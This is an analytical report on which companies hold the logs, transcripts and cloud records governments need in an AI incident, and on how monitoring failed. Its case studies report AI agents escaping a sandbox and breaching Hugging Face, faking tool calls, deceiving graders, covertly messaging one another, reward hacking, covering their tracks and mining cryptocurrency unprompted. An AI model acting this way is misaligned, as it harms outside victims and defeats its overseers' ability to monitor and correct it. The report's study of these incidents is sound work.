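# Private custody of the records governments need in an AI incident

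## What governments need to know in an AI incident, and who holds the records

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines harm as injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of people's rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. In a severe incident, a government has to establish what the system did, whether it is still acting, whom it affected and how to stop it. Crisis-relevant evidence means the records that help establish these facts.

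Companies hold most of these records. Some are with a frontier laboratory, meaning a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. Others are with the cloud provider whose computers run the system, the network operators that carry its traffic, or the organisation that suffered the harm. Each is a custodian, meaning that it physically holds a record and controls who may see it.

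### The questions of the first hours

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) presents a test case in which an unreleased frontier model copies itself out of its laboratory onto rented cloud computers. It asks who would detect this if it happened today, which agency would be responsible, and what legal powers would be needed to stop it. An official trying to answer would soon need five facts: which system acted, on whose instruction, whether it is still running, what it reached, and what would stop it.

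The system involved is often an AI agent, which is a model joined to software that lets it use tools and take many steps towards a goal. To identify the agent, investigators need to know which model it used, the exact version, the instructions its developer gave it and the tools it had.

It can be hard to tell whether someone instructed an AI agent to do what it did. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, a 2026 forensic study of an agent called OpenClaw, sorts an agent's actions into those the user directly instructed, those the agent derived from an ambiguous instruction, those it initiated itself, and those whose origin cannot be determined. The category affects what a government should do next, because a directly instructed attack points to a suspect, while one the agent initiated points to the laboratory and raises the worry that other copies of the same model might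 do the same. Sometimes the evidence will not establish which category applies, because a language model can respond differently to identical inputs, so even a complete set of inputs may not yield a single explanation.

To establish what a system reached, investigators have to trace the path it took. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a security report on an agent should contain. It argues that one input and one output may be enough to describe what went wrong with an older kind of AI system. But an agent's incident runs through a sequence of reasoning steps, tool uses, memory reads and effects on other machines, and the investigator has to rebuild that sequence from computers whose clocks and data may disagree.

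### The records and their custodians

Five kinds of record come up again and again.

A *log* is a time-stamped record of individual events, such as a prompt, a command or a login. *Telemetry* is the stream of measurements that a system sends out about its own operation, such as load, errors and security alerts. A *transcript* is the full record of one run of an agent, including its inputs, reasoning text, tool calls and outputs. The reasoning text, which the model writes before it answers or acts, is called its *chain of thought*. A *flow record* is a network operator's summary of a connection. It gives the addresses, ports, times and volume of data but not the content, much like a line on an itemised telephone bill.

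An agent's chain of thought can be evidence of why it acted. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites a case in which OpenAI's models wrote about cheating on a task before they did it, but cautions that this text does not always match the process that produced the action. The paper also says investigators should have the inputs and outputs of the surrounding software, such as filters and the code that passes commands to tools, since a fault there can look like a fault in the model.

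The table pairs the official's questions with the records most likely to help. The "usual custodian" can vary because one company can fill two roles. Google, for example, both builds models and rents out cloud computers.

| Question | Records that help | Usual custodian |
|---|---|---|
| Which system acted? | Model logs tied to a customer account; logs of the attacked machines | Laboratory; victim |
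| On whose instruction? | Transcript, including prompts and chain of thought; account details | Laboratory |
| Is it still running? | Live sessions; telemetry from rented machines; recent flow records | Laboratory; cloud provider; network operator |
| What did it reach? | Tool calls in the transcript; flow records; logs of the affected systems | Laboratory; network operator; victim |
| What would stop it? | Lists of the accounts, machines, connections and passwords it depends on | Laboratory; cloud provider; network operator; victim |

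Only the second row has a single custodian, and even there it is optimistic to assume just one. The business that deployed the agent may hold the instructions, and an inference provider (a company that runs trained models on its own computers and answers requests over the network) may be the custodian instead of the laboratory.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes how the evidence needed to trace an AI agent is split between the victim and the company hosting the model. The victim sees the harmful actions, the source accounts and the network traffic, none of which identifies the account behind the agent. The hosting company has logs that identify the account, but it sees only the text going in and out of its service, and it cannot efficiently use an outside complaint to find one session among a great many. The 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform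 for sharing AI models, was attributed only when the victim's investigation and OpenAI's were connected. Chocron and colleagues concede that human attackers leave the same gap, but argue that agents make it urgent because they act at machine speed and can do harm that no operator intended.

Their account covers only agents that call a model hosted by somebody else. An operator who runs a model entirely on machines he controls leaves no records with a laboratory, so the investigator must rely on the network operator and the victim. If the machines are rented, the cloud provider also has some records.

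When an agent uses tools, the tool providers may also hold records. *Visibility into AI Agents*, a 2024 paper on how outsiders might track agents, suggests that the deployer's logs may be more useful for learning how a tool changed the agent's behaviour, and the tool provider's logs for learning what the tool itself did. If an agent used a bank's payment system, for example, the bank would be the tool provider.

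### Having a record and being able to use it

Discussions of "access" tend to conflate four conditions: someone holds the record, the government has a right to it, the government's staff can read it, and they can act on it in time. Meeting one condition does not guarantee meeting the next.

Take a case that Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, work through. A financial firm deploys an assistant built on another company's model. Over several weeks the assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product, and then it triggers an unauthorised transaction. The firm can examine its prompts, its logs and the trail of tool calls, but it cannot inspect the model. The model's provider can test whether poisoned training data caused the behaviour. The regulator, arriving from outside, sees inputs and outputs, and for anything deeper it depends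 on the provider's cooperation, for which Dehghantanha and Homayoun find no standard procedure. All three investigate the same incident, and the regulator reaches the least certain conclusion. (The case is invented, and a regulator with strong statutory powers would do better than theirs.)

A right to a record can depend on information that only the custodian has. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) examines lawsuits over AI and other automated systems. It finds that the party asking for evidence must show why it needs the evidence, and often cannot do so without seeing some of it first. Companies also cite trade secrets, other people's privacy and the burden of producing the material. Courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of 24 proceedings where defendants sought the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses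 DNA. A government in an emergency has powers that these litigants lack, but an official drafting a demand has the same difficulty naming a record when he can only guess that it exists.

A government that obtains the records may still be unable to analyse them. Cen and colleagues list seven things that one side in such disputes has and the other lacks. Four are the familiar ones of models, data, documentation and logs. The other three are expertise, computing power and analysis software, which they think people discuss too little. They cite the *New York Times* copyright suit against Microsoft and OpenAI, in which OpenAI gave the newspapers' lawyers two virtual machines for searching its training data. After the *Times* had spent more than 150 hours on the work, the programs and search results on one machine disappeared, and each side blamed the other. The lawyers formally had access throughout.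 Training data is far bulkier than the logs of a single incident, so the comparison is limited, but a government that received thousands of agent transcripts at short notice would face a similar problem.

Governments also need this information in time to act on it. *The Law of Stop*, a 2026 study of the law on interrupting AI agents, cites a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute that treats observability and controllability as the two conditions of incident response. Officials need both, because they can't act on what they see without a means of intervening, and a shutdown order has to name what is to be shut down. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk, and finds no clear threshold at which such an incident should trigger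 an emergency response. Some of the evidence closest to the event, such as the working memory of the chips running the model, exists only briefly, and operators rarely save it.

Mengesha and colleagues go further. They argue that laws requiring companies to report incidents rest on the assumption that the recipient can attribute, contain and remedy them, and that a state with only some of the necessary capabilities "may effectively hold nothing". This is a strong conclusion to draw from limited evidence, since they rated only 13 of 65 government capabilities, each at most twice, and call the numbers illustrative. The weaker claim that a report changes little if nobody at the receiving office can interpret it or act on it seems hard to dispute.

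### Why companies hold them

The simplest reason private companies hold these records is that they own the technology. Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, contrasts AI with the early internet, which grew out of a US Defense Department project and kept publicly designed protocols after private firms moved in. Private laboratories built frontier AI with private money, and Kim cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that nearly 90 percent of the notable models released in 2024 came from industry. Private companies also own the chips and the cloud infrastructure. Records of what an AI system did are created on the machines that run it, so the owners of those machines have the records first.

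Companies also keep records for their own purposes. Engineers need error reports to repair a service, billing staff need to know which account made which request, and security staff need alerts. Dehghantanha and Homayoun observe that the people who run AI systems treat logs and traces as operational telemetry, whereas an investigator needs evidence that has a documented history of who handled it and can survive a challenge in court. A log that is adequate for running a service can still lack a field that an investigator needs.

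*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main laws and standards and finds that they usually give primary responsibility for monitoring to the organisations that develop, provide or deploy the systems. This is reasonable, as nobody else is in a position to do it, but it means those organisations make the first decision about what to record and what counts as suspicious.

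The companies also employ most of the people who can interpret the results. When the British government announced its AI Safety Institute in 2023 (since renamed the AI Security Institute), it committed £100 million over two years. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, estimates that major laboratories spend more than that in a week. It also finds that regulators generally cannot hire enough technical staff to match industry, and lack the computing power to evaluate frontier models independently. But Kim thinks the laboratories do not fully understand their own systems either, and discover what a model can do by building it and watching.

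### The information gap, and the case against closing it by moving the records

In a Chatham House paper published in March 2026, Wilkinson and colleagues argue that private companies control most of the information about what AI systems can do, how they behave and how they fail. They say this hinders any high-level response in a crisis, because governments and international bodies "cannot coordinate responses to threats they cannot see". They add that the gap will not close by itself, because developers have commercial reasons to withhold information about capabilities and security reasons to keep quiet about vulnerabilities. They therefore call for emergency channels between companies and governments to be in place before a crisis.

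This description of who holds what fits the rest of the evidence, but it is a judgement based on desk research, interviews and three past crises (the financial crash of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19). Nobody has measured how much of the information each side holds. The description also divides the information a little too neatly between companies and the state. Sidhu and colleagues point out that signs of an incident are scattered across developers, cloud providers and the businesses that build on their models, so no single actor sees all of them. They cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. A government that obtained everything a laboratory had would therefore still lack some of the information it needed.

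There are good reasons for the state to hesitate before keeping its own copies of these records. Logs of AI use contain what people typed, which can include their illnesses, legal troubles and employers' secrets, and the great majority of these people have no connection to any incident. A standing government archive of such material would be a tool for surveillance, even if it was set up for another purpose. Removing names offers limited protection because, as Sidhu and colleagues note, attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information from pseudonymised or aggregated data. The archive would also attract thieves and foreign intelligence services. The experts whom Pustozerova and colleagues consulted raised the risks of data leaking from incident reports and of attacks on the reporting infrastructure.

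Private custody already carries some of these dangers, because the laboratory stores the same conversations and thieves can attack it too. Central custody would add a second copy, gather many companies' records in one place, and give them to a body that can prosecute people.

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace a harmful agent to an account while everyone else's conversations stay with the model's host. An authorised body plants a distinctive signal where the agent will read it, such as an odd reference code in a support message, then asks the host to search a narrow window of time for that code. The host verifies the requester, limits the number of requests, logs each one for audit, and returns the matching account. The scheme needs an agent that investigators can still reach, and it assumes that the host searches faithfully and reports what it finds. That assumption is much harder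 to accept when the agent belongs to the host, as it did in the attack on Hugging Face, than when the suspect is one of the host's customers.

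## Records inside frontier AI laboratories

A laboratory that runs an agent for a customer makes a record at almost every step of the job. Each record is good evidence of some facts and poor evidence of others, so an official who asks for "the logs" may receive many records but not the one they need.

### One task, from request to result

When a customer gives an agent a task, they sign in or send a digital key that stands for an account, and the laboratory ties the task to a name, an email address and a means of payment. These account records show who is paying but not who made the request, because people share credentials, and both thieves and agents can steal them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI later reported that one of them had found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them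 where other agents could pick them up. An investigator who had only the account records for that activity would have started with the credentials' owners, who had no part in the attack.

The laboratory also stores the agent's instructions, including the customer's prompt and the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer or the deploying business adds to every session. These show what people asked the agent to do and what limits they set, but not whether the information they gave it was accurate. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. All four prompts included the statement that Claude had no internet access, which was false because someone had misconfigured the test environment. None of the prompts listed the systems Claude was allowed to attack.

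An agent can also pick up new instructions as it works, and these would not appear in its opening prompt. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) traced the messages that OpenAI's agents left for one another before and during the attack. Of 30 agents chosen at random, 9 had at some point received assignments that led back to a single coordinating agent.

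Investigators also need the exact model version. A product name is not specific enough, because a laboratory may have many checkpoints (saved copies of a model from different stages of training) that behave differently. Knowing the version lets investigators identify which other running systems might do the same thing and which model they would have to rerun to test an explanation. Laboratories themselves can lose track of versions. OpenAI's staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work using the family of models behind the attack, but then found another checkpoint from that family and shut it down on 29 July.

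When the agent begins to reason, the laboratory records its chain of thought. Anthropic at first gave this text too much weight. On 30 July it described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude's reasoning kept referring to the real internet as a simulation. After a fuller investigation, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store for most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence without the preceding context, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

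OpenAI's models, by contrast, wrote openly in their chains of thought about trying to deceive the automated graders. Together, the two cases suggest treating a chain of thought somewhat like a suspect's statement, giving more weight to a passage in which the model describes doing something forbidden than to one in which it explains why the action was harmless.

Even this rule depends on how the laboratory trained the model. If training rewards reasoning text that looks good, the model may learn to write better-looking reasoning without behaving any better. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers the exposure of chains of thought to this kind of grading. The forum post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that such accidental training makes it harder for outsiders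 to learn how aligned current models are.

To reach the linked documents, the agent has to use tools, and the transcript records each tool call and the reply. Tool calls are better evidence of actions than the reasoning around them, but they can be faked. OpenAI's agents worked out how to run one command while appearing to run another. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 7 percent of the transcripts they reviewed contained some calls faked in this way, all of them small experiments. OpenAI says that the attempts it observed did not affect the logs its graders and monitors see. The transcripts also gave approximate start and end times for each run but no time for each action. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the action times within the time and computing power available, so the investigators had to estimate them. An official needs those times to match a command to an entry in a victim's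 log or to a flow record.

The agent's commands run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what the agent can reach. Logs from the sandbox and its outbound connections can show which systems the agent reached, and they can be matched against records outside the laboratory. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had left on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed two details that connected this discovery to its own break-in. It had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in, and its investigation had found the address of an OpenAI server called Artifactory.

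Artifactory also shows that such logs can fail to identify which agent acted. It was an internal store from which agents downloaded software, and many research tasks logged in to it with the same credential, so the credential could not distinguish one agent from another. The agents also got Artifactory to fetch outside web pages for them, so a website receiving such a request would see the server and not the agent.

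While a task runs, safety classifiers score the text for signs of danger, such as a request for help with a cyberattack, and automated monitors send alerts to staff. A classifier score is an automated rating of the text and doesn't establish that anyone was harmed.

An alert in a company's records shows that the company received a warning and when, but does not by itself show that anyone with the authority to act understood it. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool at OpenAI detected an agent scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test in which agents were using Artifactory to pass messages, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this and other episodes as warnings that the company missed or did not act on.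 OpenAI says that as late as 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the messages between agents.

Finally, the customer receives the finished spreadsheet, and the laboratory keeps a copy of the output. Even a correct output may not show how the agent produced it. In one of OpenAI's training exercises, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it exactly, and received a reward for a correct answer.

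### When the laboratory is its own customer

Customers who hire an agent normally have some evidence of their own, such as their prompts, the output, their invoices and any files the agent changed on their computers. If the laboratory has lost a record or disputes what happened, a government can go to the customer. The government largely loses that option when the laboratory is training or testing a model for itself.

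A version of the spreadsheet task occurred inside OpenAI on 8 May 2026. An agent in a training run was working on a spreadsheet that relied on files in Google Drive, but it had no internet access. After reasoning at length, it tried to make Artifactory fetch the files. The attempt failed, but the agent left a file on the server. Within a week, other agents were finding notes there and writing replies. No customer had requested the work, so there was no outside account holder to notice anything odd and no recipient of the output. Outsiders know about the episode because OpenAI investigated it and chose to publish its findings.

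Internal tests may also leave fewer kinds of record than customer use. Laboratories often switch off safeguards to measure a model's full abilities, which leaves no classifier scores or blocked requests to examine. Anthropic found afterwards that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, one of its commercial models, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. OpenAI ran its customer-facing review system over a set of transcripts from the Hugging Face attack and found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. If a customer's agent had behaved the same way, the laboratories would probably have had alerts at the time.

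Other organisations sometimes have part of the record. One outside partner built all the tests in which Anthropic's four incidents occurred, so it may hold information about how it configured them. The victims have their own logs. A government that runs the test itself doesn't have to ask the laboratory for everything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of Mythos 5, in which the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

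Public sources help much less with internal work. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists about detecting out-of-control AI systems from public information. They rate transcripts published by users among the most promising sources, but an unreleased model has no public users to publish them. They also concede that many of the most revealing traces, including model telemetry and logs of internal requests, are proprietary, and that public information alone is not enough to detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence.

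### Why a transcript may not settle the cause

A complete transcript shows what an agent did on one occasion, but not whether it would usually do the same, what would have stopped it, or how training produced the behaviour. Those facts matter to a government deciding whether it is dealing with an isolated accident or a fault in every copy of the model.

To investigate its models' behaviour, Anthropic restarted them at chosen points in their transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Making it clearer that the environment was real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, although the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, but it went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

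A third model, built for internal research, stopped its attack as soon as it identified the target as real. It carried on attacking in most of Anthropic's reruns, so the original stop may have been luck, although it looks like a working safeguard in the transcript.

Reruns have their own weakness, because a reconstruction of the incident really is a simulation. Anthropic tested two newer models on a copy of the Mythos 5 scenario and found that they took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5. But every time a model took a harmful action, it had first stated, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what these results imply for the real world.

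Training records can reveal causes that began long before the incident. When OpenAI reviewed the training of the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, it found that the model had increasingly learned to probe its surroundings for unintended ways to complete a task. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp but was given no way to set the time. The agent discovered that it had full control of the machine, used that control to change the time, and received a reward. The July transcripts alone would have shown agents looking for ways around their restrictions, but not that training had rewarded this behavior.

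The test was also part of the explanation. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these may have been impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. An investigator would need results from the whole test to see that pattern.

Having the training data is not always enough to explain a model's behavior. Anthropic searched its production models and training data back to the Claude 4 series for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and could not identify a single root cause. It found examples of this reasoning in training, but they did not become more frequent as training went on, which counts against the simplest explanation, that training directly rewarded it.

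METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has listed what independent investigators would need, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The list includes the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident, interviews with staff, and the ability to search training data for similar behaviour. For deeper investigations, METR suggests retraining with parts of the data removed to see whether the behaviour changes. It acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. This work could help a government decide later whether a model is safe to switch back on, but it would not help an official in the first hours of a crisis.

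The model itself is also evidence. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and moved the affected checkpoints to restricted storage, which contains the danger while preserving the evidence. If a laboratory deleted a dangerous model, it would prevent further harm from its own copies, but investigators could not rerun the model.

### How much the laboratories watch

A laboratory can keep a transcript that no person or automated system ever examines. The laboratories' own documents from 2026 show that they were not examining important parts of their internal work as it happened.

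Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI monitored chains of thought mainly in employees' use of coding agents, not in research work such as training and testing, where the attack originated. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring to the training and evaluation of its frontier models, and says it aims to cover every task in which a model has access to tools. It is also introducing a common baseline for monitoring networks, logins and control systems across its research environments, which implies that coverage had varied between them.

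Under the new arrangements, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects something worrying. If staff cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. The company claims this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but the next incident will be harder to detect because OpenAI won't already know what to look for, as it did here.

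In a similar exercise, Anthropic tested monitors on its own incidents. New monitors that can block an action before it takes effect reliably detected the behaviour. Monitors that review chains of thought after the event detected every incident except the one involving Mythos 5, which worried Anthropic most. Because of the model's reasoning, the monitor wrongly classified that incident as taking place in a simulation.

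Anthropic's search for past incidents gives some idea of the scale of the problem. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude might have reached the internet, and found three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR, and identified a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million of them (about 2 percent) for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

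The result is reassuring only to the extent that the filter worked. An incident without the signs it was designed to detect would have stayed among the other 98 percent. The January case also went unnoticed for more than six months, although the laboratory held the transcripts throughout. A government relying on the laboratory to report it would have waited just as long.

Anthropic has admitted other gaps. In a risk assessment of one of its models, it writes that it hopes to improve its internal monitoring coverage, and thezvi's summary of the company's August risk report describes a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. Anthropic added real-time monitoring and stronger sandboxes after the July disclosures, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026).

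Nearly all of this comes from the companies' descriptions of themselves. METR provided a partial check in May 2026, when it published an assessment of risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR non-public information and access to their most capable internal models. The Decoder reports that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, sometimes trying to cover their tracks. METR (2026) argues that periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising than the usual practice of assessing a single model at release. The evidence from OpenAI supports this, since the research model that led the attack was never intended for release.

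### The June 2026 directive and the missing nationality data

A government's order sometimes depends on a record that has never existed. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US export-control directive concerning Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive required the company to suspend access for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic turned both models off for all its customers. CADE notes in *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* that the directive had not ordered a general shutdown, but that trying to comply with it had that effect in practice.

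In its statement, Anthropic wrote only that it had to disable the models for everyone "to ensure compliance". It did not confirm the widely repeated explanation that it could not tell which users were foreign nationals. The evidence for that explanation is weaker than it sounds. A press release, EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), cites unnamed reports that the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time.

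The explanation is nonetheless plausible. To apply the directive only to foreigners, Anthropic would have had to know the nationality of the person behind each session. A payment card can indicate a billing country and an internet address can suggest a location, but neither establishes citizenship, and the directive covered foreigners living in the United States. Many employees may also share a business account, and the laboratory may know only their employer. Anthropic did require 30-day retention of customers' data for Fable 5 so that it could study attempts to get around the model's safeguards. Those records could show what a user had typed, but they would be of little use for establishing the user's nationality.

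A government that wants to restrict a narrow group therefore needs to know whether the laboratory can identify that group. If it can't, the laboratory must either shut out people the order doesn't cover or risk breaking the order. Anthropic had a legal directive and no time to check identities, so shutting everyone out was the safer choice, whatever the effect on customers.

Anthropic also lacked information from the government. The company says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards. It had to infer the basis for the directive from a report it believed officials had relied on. Anthropic disputed the danger, arguing that other publicly available models could find the same software flaws, but it complied.

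Laboratories could begin collecting the nationality data they lack. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to assess users' nationality. Such controls would make it easier to apply a future order selectively. They would also require a laboratory to check every user's nationality and store the results.

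## Records held by cloud and computing providers

Laboratories can log only what happens on systems they control. Mengesha and colleagues describe a test case in which a model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. The laboratory's records would stop when the model left, and the company renting out the computers would hold the best evidence of what happened next.

Policy papers call these companies compute providers, where "compute" means processing power. They include Amazon, Microsoft and Google as well as smaller firms such as CoreWeave. A provider knows in detail which machines a customer uses and for how long, but it knows much less about what the customer does with them, largely because providers designed their services that way.

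### What a provider sees without reading customer data

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes what providers record, based on company privacy policies and interviews with commercial providers in late 2023 and early 2024. New customers give a name, an email address, a telephone number and a means of payment, and sometimes an identity document. Providers also log the time, IP address and device type of each visit. These records can link a machine to a person, but they are the easiest to fake.

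Records are more reliable when the customer rents machines. The provider bills for the machines, so it has to know how many AI chips it supplied, how it connected them and how many hours they were in use. Heim and colleagues judge that customers would find this information very difficult or impossible to alter. Providers also charge for storage by volume and meter the data entering and leaving their data centres.

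Providers also keep records to help them maintain their machines. They measure power consumption and the traffic between machines, and some measure how heavily each chip is used. A customer can distort these readings by running its software inefficiently, but the work then takes longer and costs more.

Administrative actions leave records too. The provider's management software receives each request to create, change or delete a machine, and it allocates the hardware. Many customers also use the provider's firewall, which raises an alert when a machine makes a connection that breaks the firewall's rules.

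| Record | What it can help establish | How a customer might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Account and payment details | Who rented the machines | False or stolen details |
| Machines rented and hours in use | When the activity began, how large it is, whether it continues | Very difficult |
| Data volumes in and out | Whether something large, such as a copied model, arrived or left | Spreading the transfer over time |
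| Power, chip activity, traffic between machines | What kind of work the machines are doing | Running the work inefficiently |
| Administrative actions | Which account started, changed or deleted a machine | Acting through somebody else's account |
| Firewall alerts | Whether a machine tried to reach something it should not | Disguising the traffic |

How much a provider can see also depends on what it sells. Most customers rent virtual machines, which run on top of the provider's own software. Others rent "bare metal", a whole physical computer on which the customer controls all the software. The provider can't monitor a bare-metal machine from the inside, but it still controls the network around it. If the cloud company is also the inference provider, it may have prompts and outputs like those a laboratory holds.

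### What encryption, contracts and confidential computing hide

*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) compares the protections that Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer their cloud customers. All three can encrypt stored data. A provider that has the key can decrypt a file if a court orders it to. But Amazon and Microsoft let customers keep their own keys, in which case the provider can hand over only encrypted data.

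Contracts restrict what the providers may do with data they can read. Amazon promises not to access customer content without consent unless the law or a binding government order requires it. Microsoft denies its staff access by default, and says it builds no backdoors and gives no government its encryption keys. Google's terms are looser, since they let it process customer data to provide, secure and monitor its services. A provider may therefore refuse an official's informal request but comply with a valid order.

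A chip normally has to work on decrypted data, so data that is otherwise encrypted is readable in memory while a program runs. Confidential computing uses hardware protection to keep data encrypted in memory, so that the cloud provider cannot read it. All three companies sell confidential computing. In Amazon's version, as Lu describes it, maintenance staff can run only a short list of commands, none of which can reach customer data. A legal order can't make a provider produce data it cannot read. Lu argues that some monitoring rules would in effect require providers to build new decryption tools, which in the United States would also raise constitutional objections.

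Even so, confidential computing leaves most of the records in the table intact, because the provider still allocates the machine, bills for it and carries its traffic. If a runaway model were operating inside a protected machine, the provider could report which account was paying, when the machine started and how much data had left it. The provider could also switch the machine off, but it could not confirm that the model was inside or save a readable copy of the memory before doing so.

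Heim and colleagues similarly write that providers routinely cut off accounts but cannot cut off a particular model without seeing the customer's code or data. An official therefore has to give the provider an account or a machine to look for, not just the name of a model.

A customer could use the same hardware to prove to a regulator that it had run a certain safety test, or had not trained on certain data, without revealing anything else. In 2024, Heim and colleagues found that nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial use. The techniques also depend on a customer who wants to prove something, so they would be of little help with a stolen account or an agent acting on its own.

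### The mining agent on Alibaba Cloud

A cloud provider's security records can reveal an agent's behaviour before its developers notice it. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report mostly about training methods, describes how this happened to a team training an agent model called ROME on Alibaba Cloud. Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first learned of the problem from these alerts, not from the measurements it used to follow the training.

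The team first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as a badly configured network rule or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular times and across several training runs. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its system telemetry and training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the model's logs recorded the agent starting the steps that led to the traffic.

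The agent had diverted chips from training to cryptocurrency mining. In another instance, it had opened a connection to an outside computer, which could have weakened the team's control of the machine. Nobody had prompted it to do either, and neither was necessary for its tasks.

The firewall records alone pointed to the wrong cause, an intruder using the server to mine cryptocurrency, because that produces much the same alerts. The model's logs showed what had happened, but the team needed the firewall's timestamps to know which of the many training episodes to examine. The team could match the two sets of records because it held both. A provider with an unrelated customer would have had only the alerts, and might reasonably have told the customer that someone had hacked its server.

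A count of computing use would probably have missed the episode. The team had already reserved the chips, so the bill would have listed the same chip hours whether the chips were used for training or mining. *Let It Flow* does not report how many chips the agent diverted or how long the mining lasted, and its account rests on the team's reading of its own logs.

### The provider as a second witness

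The idea that governments should make systematic use of cloud providers owes much to *Governing Through the Cloud*. Heim and colleagues were concerned that governments learned about frontier AI mainly from its developers, which have reasons to slant what they report. A cloud provider has its own records of the same activity. The paper compares a cloud provider to a bank, which has to know its customers, keep records of their transactions and sometimes refuse their business.

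"Governing Through the Cloud" gives providers four roles: securing infrastructure, keeping records, verifying customers' claims, and enforcing rules by withdrawing access. Record keeping matters most after an incident and requires the fewest new measures. The provider keeps information about customers and their usage, and usually discloses it only under existing legal authority. Regulators might see high-level usage figures on request, but the details stay confidential unless an investigation or court case needs them.

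Verification requires more of the provider and would begin with the customer's identity. Heim and colleagues propose concentrating on the few customers able to rent enough chips for frontier AI, and borrowing from the checks banks make on high-risk clients, including finding out who ultimately owns a company. They warn that a well-funded criminal could still hide behind false documents.

In *workload classification*, a provider would work out what kind of job a customer is running without reading its code. The provider would first list the hardware configurations it offers that are large enough for frontier training. It would then collect examples of how different jobs behave on them and use these to set thresholds or train a classifier. Customers who requested such hardware would have to declare what they planned to use it for, and the provider would check the declaration against measurements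 of the job.

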